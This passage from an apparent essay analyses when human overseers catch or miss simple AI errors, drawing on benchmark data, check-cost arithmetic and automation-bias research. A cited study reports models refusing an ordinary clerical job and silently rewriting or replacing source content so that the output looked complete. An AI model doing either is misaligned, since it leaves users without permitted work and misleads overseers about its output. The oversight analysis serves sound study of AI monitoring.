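Both studies tested a version of GPT-3.5, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the disagreement, but the range of difficulty might. The school questions ran only from fourth grade to the end of high school, whereas Zhou and colleagues used sums of one to 100 digits and science questions from basic to graduate level. Their measures of difficulty, such as the number of digits to carry, also tracked the amount of work involved. A longer sum is more work for both a person and a model, but a geometry question that baffles most 14-year-olds may be no more work for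 a model than a question about fractions.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, models tended to do worse on the kinds of questions that people did better on. People did best on questions about images, with 84% correct, and worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation, with 76%. Models got 83% of the visual questions right and 98% of the mathematical ones. Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Kelly and colleagues caution that only the order of the categories is comparable, because the human figures include questions that were later dropped. They also wrote all the questions to make models fail.

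How hard people find a problem may predict a model's errors fairly well within one kind of task but badly between kinds, which would fit most of these results. If so, an overseer could expect more mistakes in adding a long column of figures than a short one, but could not infer from a model's success at calculus that it can count the boxes in a photograph.

### When a check pays

How low an error rate has to be before an overseer can sensibly stop checking depends on the costs. Let e be the error rate and d the detection rate, as before. Let L be the loss from an error that gets through, and k the cost of checking one output. A check prevents an average loss of e × d × L, so it pays when

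e × d × L > k.

Suppose d is 0.8, L is $100 and k is $1. A check then saves $1.60 on average when the error rate is 2%, but only 16 cents when it is 0.2%. The break-even rate is k / (d × L), or 1.25%.

A wrong belief about e can therefore reverse the decision. An overseer who believes the rate is 0.2% when it is 2% will check nothing, and over 1,000 outputs will lose $600 more than one who checks everything. An overseer who believes it is 2% when it is 0.2% will check everything and waste $840. In this example unjustified distrust is the more expensive mistake, and it may also last longer, since nobody reports a check that found nothing.

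The loss from a missed error matters as much as the error rate. The table keeps the same detection rate and the same $1 cost per check.

| Loss from a missed error | Error rate above which a check pays |
|---|---|
| $10 | 12.5% |
| $100 | 1.25% |
| $1,000 | 0.125% |
| $10,000 | 0.0125% |

A model that can reasonably go unchecked when it tags holiday photographs may need every output checked when it copies doses into prescriptions, even if its error rate is the same. The view that trust is mostly earned is therefore most plausible for tasks where mistakes do little harm.

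The rule undervalues checks because it ignores the evidence they give the overseer about the error rate, e. An overseer who correctly stops checking when e is 0.2% will not find out if a change in the model or the work raises it to 2%.

### What *Humanity's First Exam* measured

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change names, wording or layout but require the same skill. Every model tried every prompt six times without tools. The top five models failed between 2.2% and 4.4% of their attempts, while the weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, failed 31%.

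All of these rates are above 1.25%. If ordinary simple work resembled these prompts, checking would be worthwhile in the example above for all 18 models.

But these are not error rates for ordinary simple work, because the researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they put the variants through a similar test. Suppose only one in ten ordinary simple tasks would have passed this filter, and the best model almost never fails the other nine. Its 2.2% failure rate on the benchmark would then correspond to about 0.2% in ordinary work, and checking would no longer be worthwhile. Overseers can't determine from the benchmark whether checking is worthwhile for their own tasks.

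Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the prompts, so the filter did not pick out those models' own mistakes, but it did favour weaknesses that many models share. In one family of prompts about the arrangement of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that variant, and only 11 attempts at the other three combined. An overseer who asks a second model to check the first could easily get the same wrong answer twice.

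The human results are the benchmark's best evidence for trusting the models. Four people attempted each seed prompt with pen and paper, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the final set. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher across all the prompts. Selection raised the human score, because the researchers kept a seed only if at least three of the four people solved it. On SimpleBench, Claude Fable scored 81.9%, close to the human baseline of 83.7%, which came from only nine people.

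People make slips, and most workplaces tolerate them. A manager who wouldn't recheck a careful clerk's counting has no obvious reason to recheck a model that counts at least as well. The comparison is less reassuring when the model makes mistakes that people don't expect. A manager knows roughly which jobs make a clerk careless, but the negative correlation between human and model accuracy suggests that a manager who used this knowledge to decide which of the model's outputs to check would pick the wrong ones.

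### The strict measure of consistency

The benchmark's main score is much lower than its pass@1. *Family pass^4* estimates the probability that a model gets all 16 attempts right when it tries each of the four prompts in a family four times. If c of a model's six attempts at a prompt were correct, its score for that prompt is the share of all possible sets of four attempts that contain only correct ones:

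pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Kelly and colleagues multiply the four prompts' scores together to get the family's score, then average over the 136 families.

The measure is very sensitive to single mistakes. A prompt scores 1 if all six attempts are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. One mistake in a family's 24 attempts therefore cuts its score from 100% to 33%. The top five models averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five scored 100% on the most lenient measure, which requires only one success in 16 attempts.

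Pass@1 is the relevant figure for an overseer who handles one output at a time. Family pass^4 is stricter, so a score of 85.8% does not mean that a model gets 14% of simple tasks wrong. The stricter measure suits an automated process in which one failure can spoil the whole run.

### Images, small models and low settings

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned these labels, and a second model that repeated the work put the visual share at 72%. A high visual share is partly to be expected, because 58% of the benchmark's prompts include an image. Still, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on family pass^4 for text-only prompts, and between 64% and 89% for prompts with images. These results justify more trust in the models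 for text tasks, such as reading a typed invoice, than for image tasks, such as counting stock in a photograph.

Many of the wrong answers were also nearly right. In 40% of cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, so an overseer could not have caught the error by checking whether the answer looked roughly plausible.

The failure rate depended heavily on which version of a product answered. GPT-6 Astra failed 3.2% of its attempts, while GPT-6 Luna, a small, fast model with the same number in its name, failed 25.2%. An overseer who had read about Astra but was using Luna would have expected about an eighth of the actual errors. A single model's failure rate can also vary with its settings. Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before answering, and lowering this from the highest setting to low raised GPT-6.2 Astra's failure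 rate from 2.2% to 5.1%.

More reasoning helped far more with text than with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. An overseer whose system runs at low effort may therefore see more mistakes even in simple arithmetic.

### How small error rates add up

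A job with many steps can fail often even if each step rarely does. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | All 5 steps succeed | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent's overseer may see only the finished result, so the error rate in the checking rule is the rate for the whole job. Suppose that checking a 20-step job costs $10, catches 80% of bad results and saves $100 for each one caught. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, about a third of jobs contain an error and a check saves $27 on average. At 99.9% per step, a check saves $1.60 on average, which is less than it costs. An overseer watching individual steps would struggle to notice the difference between these two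 success rates, even though checking is worthwhile only at the lower one.

These figures assume that one wrong step ruins the job and that errors are independent. Agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it, which makes the true success rate higher. If errors instead came in clusters, so that 2% of jobs went wrong at every step and the rest were flawless, there would still be an average of 0.4 wrong steps per job, but 98% of jobs would succeed. The failed jobs would also be easy to recognise, with 20 mistakes in each.

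*Humanity's First Exam* contains evidence for both patterns. Errors cluster strongly when the same prompt is repeated. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.2% chance of failing a given attempt and a 2.1% chance of failing four attempts in a row at the same prompt, so when it failed a prompt once, it almost always failed every time. But failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on very similar prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if its results on the four prompts in a family had been independent.

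Most routine work resembles the near-twins, because each invoice or photograph is new. Treating errors as independent is therefore probably a reasonable first guess for a job whose steps use different inputs, though errors would cluster if later steps relied on an early mistake. Failures on similar prompts are only weakly linked, which also limits what an overseer can learn from a spot check. Among the top 12 models, most of the prompt families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts, so an overseer who tried one of the other three would probably have seen nothing wrong.

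### When repeated runs disagree

An overseer can look for errors by running a task three times and taking the majority answer. If a model fails 2% of the time at random, the majority will be wrong in at most 0.12% of cases. If it fails the same 2% of tasks every time, the majority will still be wrong in 2% of cases. Repetition would therefore catch almost none of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors. It would catch more of the errors made by GPT-6 Luna, which had a 25.2% chance of failing a single attempt and a 14.6% chance of failing four in a row.

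This contrast fits what Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found in models from the summer of 2025. They split a model's errors into *bias*, the part that is the same on every run, and *variance*, the part that changes from run to run:

error = bias² + variance.

If a model always answers "five" when there are four mugs, its error is all bias. On easy tasks, variance made up a smaller share of larger models' errors, so their remaining mistakes were more consistent. On hard tasks, greater size did not reduce that share and sometimes increased it. In every setting, variance made up a larger share when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. As models improve, then, rerunning a simple task may not expose the errors that remain, while long agent jobs may still go wrong in different ways each time.

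Run-to-run differences can be much larger in ordinary office work than in laboratory tests. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, gave 12 models a clerical job through their public websites. Each model read a 60-question medical exam and filled in a table with eight details about every question, such as its type, its score and the chapter it came from. Each did the job three times, in May and June 2026. An entry counted as correct only if all eight details were right.

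The median model got 99.2% of its entries right in completed runs, but the median fell to 66.7% when the researchers counted failed runs as zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash was perfect in one run and refused the job in the other two. Kimi K2.6 was perfect twice, then hit a limit on its platform. Someone who tried either model once and saw a perfect run would have had good reason to trust it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfect in all three runs, so a single trial would have given the right impression of that model. Three runs of one exam are too few to establish a failure rate for any of the 12 models.

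Many of these failures need not worry an overseer much, because a refusal or a missing table is obvious and the overseer can try again. Others looked like finished work. GPT-5.5 completed all three runs, but only 25.6% of its entries were fully correct, mainly because it shortened or rewrote each question's list of topics. On one question, four models replaced the examiner's rating of the required level of understanding with their own. The resulting tables had no gaps, so an overseer would have had to compare them with the original exam to find the changes.

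## The view that simple mistakes repel users instead of escaping them

An overseer who notices a simple mistake may trust the system too little. Someone who sees a model miscount mugs might stop using it for invoices, even if it handles invoices better than they do. On this view, an absurd blunder reduces trust in a system more than a famous proof increases it, and the main danger is that people reject or redo good work.

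If people assume a system has a single level of ability, seeing it fail at something easy could destroy their trust in it, just as seeing it succeed at something hard could inflate that trust. In the earlier worked example, one easy failure more than cancelled out a success on a hard problem.

### How easy mistakes damage trust elsewhere

In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two studies of people who searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed either easy targets or difficult ones. In the second, it made mistakes either only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones, and it either missed real targets or reported targets that were not there.

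In both studies, people whose aid made mistakes on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials than people whose aid made mistakes only on difficult trials. In the first study this distrust was unwarranted, because an aid that missed only easy targets caught every difficult one. The distrust also led people to lower their *decision criterion*, the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target, and they did worse overall. Misses and false alarms by the aid had similar effects.

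In these studies, failures on easy tasks lowered people's trust on hard ones. For a headline result to make overseers miss simple mistakes, success on a hard task would have to raise their trust on easy ones, and Madhavan and colleagues did not test that.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) found that mistakes on easy items can also distort people's view of a system's overall accuracy. In the study, 225 people read 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket, each labelled "laptop" or "jacket", and said whether each label was right. The sentences ranged from easy, such as one asking for pockets and a hood, to impossible to classify with any confidence, such as one about buying a cheap new one. The researchers had sorted the sentences by how many people in an earlier group chose the correct label, but they did not tell participants how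 difficult each sentence was.

Three groups of 45 people saw labels that were 73% accurate, with 8 mistakes in 30. The groups differed only in where the mistakes fell.

| Sentences with the eight mistakes | Approximate detection rate | Accuracy that participants perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 66% |
| Difficult | 50% | 73% |
| Impossible | 36% | 78% |

The detection rates follow from how often participants accepted the labels. In the second group, for example, eight of the ten difficult sentences had wrong labels, and participants accepted 58% of the ten. The other groups accepted about 90% of the correct labels on the same sentences. If the second group did so too, then

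0.58 = (0.2 × 0.9) + 0.8 × (1 − d),

which gives a detection rate, d, of 0.5.

People who saw easy mistakes caught nearly all of them, and afterwards judged the labels as if there had been ten mistakes instead of eight. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more readily in hindsight. When people were unsure about a sentence, they tended to accept the label. These findings favour the view that simple mistakes repel people rather than escape their notice. But participants had to judge every label, which few overseers do, and they weren't told that a machine had produced the labels.

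Dreyfuss and Raux looked for a similar reaction among likely users of a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers parents' questions on ParentData.org and sometimes misunderstands them. From its records, they chose pairs of conversations in which differently worded versions of the same question had both received useless answers. Parents had rated the answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a more reasonable misunderstanding than the other.

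Dreyfuss and Raux illustrate the difference with a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. A reply about where in the car to install the seat doesn't help, but a person might have misunderstood the question that way. A reply about the best brand of baby food is equally unhelpful, but much stranger.

In the experiment, 451 current or expecting parents saw the more reasonable failures and 454 saw the less reasonable ones. Belief in the chatbot's performance fell by 80% more among those who saw the less reasonable failures, and trust fell by 75% more. The researchers then let everyone choose a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles. Among parents who had seen the less reasonable failures, 39% chose the chatbot and 1.3% (about six people) went on to use it. Among the others, 49% chose it and 3.3% (about 15 people) used it. Because so few people used the chatbot, the evidence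 of a lasting effect is weak.

Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so many of those who turned away probably gave up a good tool. But the researchers showed both groups only failures. A regular user would see one strange answer among many useful ones and might forgive it more easily.

### Rejecting a system that does better

Losing trust in a system does harm if the alternative is worse. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which more than 2,300 people had a choice between a statistical model and a less accurate human forecaster. In three of the studies, participants used application data to forecast how well business-school students had done. In the other two, they estimated where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers.

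In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to see how the model's forecasts compared with the true results, how a human's forecasts compared, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was a stranger.

People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for students, and 90–97% more for airline passengers. Yet in all four studies, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but as a group they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a human's mistakes did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose the human. In the first study, people would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model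 and $1.38 by relying on themselves.

Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, and it may also worsen forecasts outside the laboratory. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), cites a survey of 240 firms. Many of the firms did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors, although better-run firms may have been more likely to adopt algorithms.

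When Dietvorst and colleagues ran their studies, examples of machines outperforming people came mostly from statistical forecasting. They now include many simple tasks. Most of the models in *Humanity's First Exam* made fewer mistakes than the people who tried its questions. An overseer who sees a model miscount one picture and then does all the counting by hand could therefore add more errors than they remove.

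However, the comparison with simple mistakes is loose. Nobody can forecast a student's career exactly, so the model's mistakes were not simple. Participants also had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or reject them, whereas an overseer can often correct a wrong output. This difference matters because the follow-up found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

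People can also reject a system and still overestimate how often it is right. In the largest study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly. Those who had seen no forecasts said about 30. Those who had seen ten of the model's forecasts said about 15, which was still too high, since the true figure was six. Seeing the model's errors had also made them less willing to use it.

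Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts thought the model's estimates would be off by an average of 6.5 ranks, but the true figure was a little over four. They overestimated both how often the model would be exactly right and how far off it would be on average. The first error is more relevant to routine work such as copying a figure into a form, where an answer is either right or wrong.

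### An experiment in which easy mistakes did no extra harm

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but found no clear difference. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest or the most complex.

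Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams and earned 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects to succeed half the time, and who ignores effort and risk, should bid 25 cents.

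The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People bid 23 cents on average after seeing easy failures and 25 cents after seeing hard ones. That gap could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.16).

Despite this result, the kind of error may still matter. Two more failures lowered the average bid by only two or three cents, and easy failures could have an effect of that size without contradicting the data. Easy failures also did slightly more damage to participants' ratings of how well AI would perform for them, so they may have changed some beliefs without changing bids.

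The effect may also depend on what people already know about AI. Among participants who had seen five easy failures, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid nine cents less than those who did so at least weekly. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the groups were small. If the difference holds up, the overseers who hear most about headline results may be the least disturbed by a simple mistake. They might have more faith in the technology or have already heard about such mistakes.

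Anthis and colleagues explain their main result in terms of alignment and clarity. *Alignment* is how well the pattern of a system's failures matches what the user expected. *Clarity* is how sure the user is about where the system fails. People are comfortable relying on a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, because they know where it fails. In the experiment, failures on simple diagrams were less aligned with expectations than failures on hard ones. But participants could probably see either pattern about equally well, because the diagrams came roughly in order of difficulty and were followed by a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues propose testing the explanation with failures that depend on something harder to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels.

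The averages could also hide a sensible response. Participants who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, and those who saw the opposite pattern should have done the reverse. Since the later diagrams included both kinds, the two groups could have had similar average bids despite reaching opposite conclusions about the tool.

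Clarity would help explain why the parents reacted more strongly. Parents can't tell from an answer about baby food which question the chatbot will misunderstand next. Many current failures on simple tasks are similarly hard to predict. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the better models often failed one prompt but succeeded on three others that required the same skill. An overseer who sees such a failure can't easily tell which tasks to avoid, so they may avoid them all.

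### Errors that nobody sees

All of these studies showed participants the system's mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people how the system had performed, as did Anthis and colleagues. Dreyfuss and Raux showed them a selection of failures, and Papenmeier and colleagues asked them to judge every label. An overseer who doesn't open most outputs gets much less information. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to use algorithms more willingly "when errors are unseen".

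The number of errors an overseer sees depends on how many outputs they check. The table assumes 1,000 outputs, an error rate of 2% and a detection rate of 0.8. It also assumes that the overseer chooses which outputs to check at random.

| Share checked | Errors seen, on average | Chance of seeing none | Errors that pass, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | almost 0% | 4 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 4% | 16.8 |
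| 5% | 0.8 | 45% | 19.2 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 85% | 19.8 |

Two overseers of the same system could therefore make opposite mistakes. One checks everything, sees 16 simple errors and gives up on a system that is right 98% of the time. The other checks 1%, probably sees no errors, and has no reason to start checking more. Headline results could affect which mistake an overseer makes, because first impressions influence how much they check at the start.

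Opening an output is not always enough, because some mistakes are easier to notice than others. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2006), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Illinois, reports three experiments with automation that tended either to miss things or to raise false alarms. The errors affected how people used the automation in general, not only how they responded to the kind of signal that had been wrong. When the researchers made the errors less noticeable, these broader effects disappeared. A stock count that is off by one may therefore damage trust less than an absurd count. Near misses like this were common in *Humanity's First Exam*.

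Distrust can also reduce the number of missed errors. Many overseers can't stop using a system because their employer has chosen it, and those who lose faith in it may check more of its work. In the example above, checking all of the system's work instead of 5% would cut the number of missed errors from about 19 to four, but it would take time to do the 950 extra checks. These experiments don't show whether people would respond that way, because most measured whether people would use a system or agree with it, and none let participants decide how much of its work to check.

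Overseers learn of some errors without checking for them, such as when a customer complains about a bill or the accounts fail to balance. Reports of mistakes also spread, as when ChatGPT miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Such reports could counteract headlines about solved problems, but they may have less effect than the mistakes in these experiments, which participants saw for themselves. A complaint also comes only after the error has got past the overseer. If a summary leaves out a "not" and no reader notices, the overseer's trust doesn't fall.

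## The view that errors are missed through inattention, whatever the overseer believes

An overseer can know a system's error rate exactly and still miss many of its errors. Someone who checks 500 invoices, about ten of them wrong, spends most of the day confirming correct totals, and it is hard to keep reading closely. On this view, people stop looking carefully at any system that is nearly always right, whether it proves theorems or sorts parcels, and they would miss as many errors if they had never heard of its headline results.

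### Where the attention goes

Psychologists developed this argument by studying cockpits and control rooms, before language models existed. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) traces both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. An operator with several jobs gives less attention to a reliable automated system, which seldom needs it, and more to the other jobs. This is often sensible, but it causes trouble when the system fails while the operator is busy with another job. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

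Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose system's reliability varied.

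Some of the constant systems were unreliable throughout, so a belief that the system was excellent can't easily explain the result. But when watching for malfunctions was the only task, people did it very well, and the system's reliability made no difference. An overseer with nothing else to do might therefore catch most errors, but researchers at OpenAI have to divide their attention because they often run several coding agents at once.

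### Errors of omission and commission

A person makes an *error of omission* by failing to respond to a problem that the automated system didn't point out, and an *error of commission* by following the system's advice when it is wrong. Suppose an editor asks a model to list the mistakes in a draft. If the list leaves out a misspelt name and the editor prints the name uncorrected, that is an error of omission. If the model "corrects" a name that was right and the editor accepts the change, that is an error of commission.

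Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics: blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois in Chicago, and two colleagues produced both kinds of error in a basic flight simulator. They divided 80 student volunteers into two groups. One group had only the instruments, and the other also had an automated aid that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students who had it missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even though the instruments were always right. In these cases, they responded correctly far less often than the students who had only the instruments.

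The unaided students' success shows that the events were easy enough to notice. The aided students missed events that they could probably have noticed without help, much as an overseer might accept a wrong total that they would never have produced themselves.

Parasuraman and Manzey may overstate their case when they conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In a study of two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, probably because someone who has learned to doubt the system's advice can check it, but still doesn't know where to look when the system gives none. A second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

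Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it can mislead people about why these errors happen. Several mechanisms can make someone look over-reliant, and training addresses only some of them. A manager who assumes that staff trust the system too much may lecture them about its weaknesses when they need fewer interruptions.

### Checking everything and still missing the error

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, recorded what people looked at before they accepted wrong advice. In their experiment, 88 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft while doing two smaller tasks. When a fault occurred, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They had spent about four hours learning to run the system and diagnose faults by themselves,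 and had passed a test. The researchers told them that the aid was imperfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

The aid gave five or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. For half the students, it also gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
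|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Eleven students accepted it. Six had not looked at all the information they needed. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have taken it in, and the fifth noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. A manager who only counted clicks would have thought all five had checked fully.

These students had the training and the warning, and their only reason to think well of the aid was that it had mostly worked. One in five of those who had not experienced an earlier failure still accepted the wrong diagnosis, which is good evidence that people can miss errors without an impressive benchmark result to mislead them. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the share ranged from 21% to 75% in earlier studies with a similar task.

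Two results fit the view less well. If attention fades as a system keeps being right, more students should have accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Slightly fewer did, although the groups were too small for the difference to mean much. Students who had seen the aid fail once early on also checked its later, correct diagnoses more thoroughly, looking at 97.4% of the information needed to verify them, compared with 92.0% for the others. They also trusted the aid less. They may have checked more because they now thought it less accurate, in which case belief does affect attention, or the failure may have made them more alert.

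The form of the advice may matter too. In a study by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, automated aids improved pilots' decisions about ice on the aircraft when the aids were right and worsened them when the aids were wrong. The harm was greater when an aid recommended an action than when it only described the ice. Current AI systems usually deliver a finished answer, which is closer to a recommendation. But in Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, with 56 students, complacency and automation bias did not depend on how much of the job the aid did.

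### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this *prevalence effect* in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and describes it as hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

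A good system's wrong outputs are rare, like the targets in these experiments. The comparison is inexact because participants know what they are looking for, whereas an overseer may have to notice a wrong date in one document and a missing "not" in the next.

A person may miss targets because they can't tell them from other things, or because they want too much evidence before reporting one. Researchers measure these separately. Let H be the share of targets a person reports and F the share of target-free images in which they wrongly report one. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

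sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Someone who reports 90% of targets, with false alarms on 10% of the other images, has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. Someone who reports only 70%, with false alarms on 2%, has almost the same sensitivity, 2.58, but a criterion of 0.76. Both distinguish targets from other images about equally well, but the person who misses more requires stronger evidence before reporting a target.

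*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The true average may be lower, because effects were larger in smaller studies, which tends to happen when researchers don't publish weak results.

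This finding complicates the inattention view. People's expectations partly determine how much evidence they want. If overseers miss rare errors because they have learned to expect few, then their belief that errors are rare is part of the cause, even though it is true.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 60 people who each looked for a T among Ls about 1,400 times. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, the rarity of the targets explained little more once the researchers accounted for this. Finding a T among Ls needs no expertise, so missing one is close to missing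 a simple error.

Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering is the whole cause. Several of their statistical models fitted the data almost equally well, and much earlier work suggests that rarity also has a direct effect. They also couldn't control whose mind wandered, so people who were bad at the search may have been more likely to drift off. Still, the result suggests why people miss rare targets even when they have no other task, since their own thoughts can compete for attention just as a second task can.

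Laboratory figures probably exaggerate how much the rarity of errors affects most overseers. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and few overseers get that feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people did the reverse, and began to count borderline cases as members of a category as clear examples became rarer. An overseer who went weeks without seeing a serious mistake might likewise start to flag awkward phrasing.

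### How fewer errors can mean more misses

An improvement in the system can thus make the overseer worse at catching the errors that remain, but the total number of missed errors can still fall. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people detected 93% of targets at the higher target rate and 70% at the lower one. In 1,000 images, they would miss 35 of 500 targets at the higher rate and three of ten at the lower rate, a drop in misses of more than 90%.

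Suppose an overseer reads every output, and let m be the share of errors missed, which is 1 − d. If the error rate falls from e₁ to e₂ while the share missed rises from m₁ to m₂, fewer errors get through as long as

m₂ / m₁ < e₁ / e₂.

If the error rate halves, for example, more errors go undetected only if the share that overseers miss more than doubles. The table shows this for 1,000 outputs, using invented detection rates.

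| Error rate | Detection rate | Errors that occur | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 40 | 8 |
| 2% | 70% | 20 | 6 |
| 2% | 55% | 20 | 9 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 5 | 5 |

If the error rate is halved from 4%, fewer errors get through as long as the overseer still detects more than 60% of them, and more get through if detection falls below that. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, fewer errors get through than before even if the overseer notices none of them. Inattention is therefore most likely to cancel out an improvement when the improvement is small.

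These figures hold the amount of work constant, but an organisation that gets a better system may well use it more. If the error rate halves, the detection rate falls from 80% to 70%, and the organisation doubles the number of outputs, the overseer misses 12 errors instead of eight. A manager who still assumed a detection rate of 80% would expect the overseer to miss eight.

A lower detection rate also makes each check less worthwhile. In the earlier example, halving the detection rate from 80% to 40% would raise the break-even error rate from 1.25% to 2.5%.

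### Automation bias with current AI

Most of these experiments used simple automation or none. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence of automation bias in people using generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They also cite evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis, and note that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

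Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took more effort. This fits the inattention view, since the extra effort doesn't make the AI more accurate. But participants who felt more favourable towards AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions, which fits the view that people miss errors because they trust AI too much. The experiment didn't randomise attitudes, so this difference could have another cause, such as enthusiasts working faster, but anyone who thinks beliefs about AI make no difference still has to explain it.

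Bengio and colleagues allow that people may miss errors either because they overlook the signs or because they consider the system's judgement better than their own. They also report that clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. Loss of skill could therefore lead overseers to miss more errors in specialised work, but it is less likely to matter in simple tasks such as counting mugs.

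### When people hear that errors are rare

The inattention view explains well why people miss errors they could easily have caught, and why warnings help so little. It is also compatible with Papenmeier and colleagues' finding that people caught nearly all the wrong labels on easy sentences, because errors in that experiment were common and nobody could skip a check.

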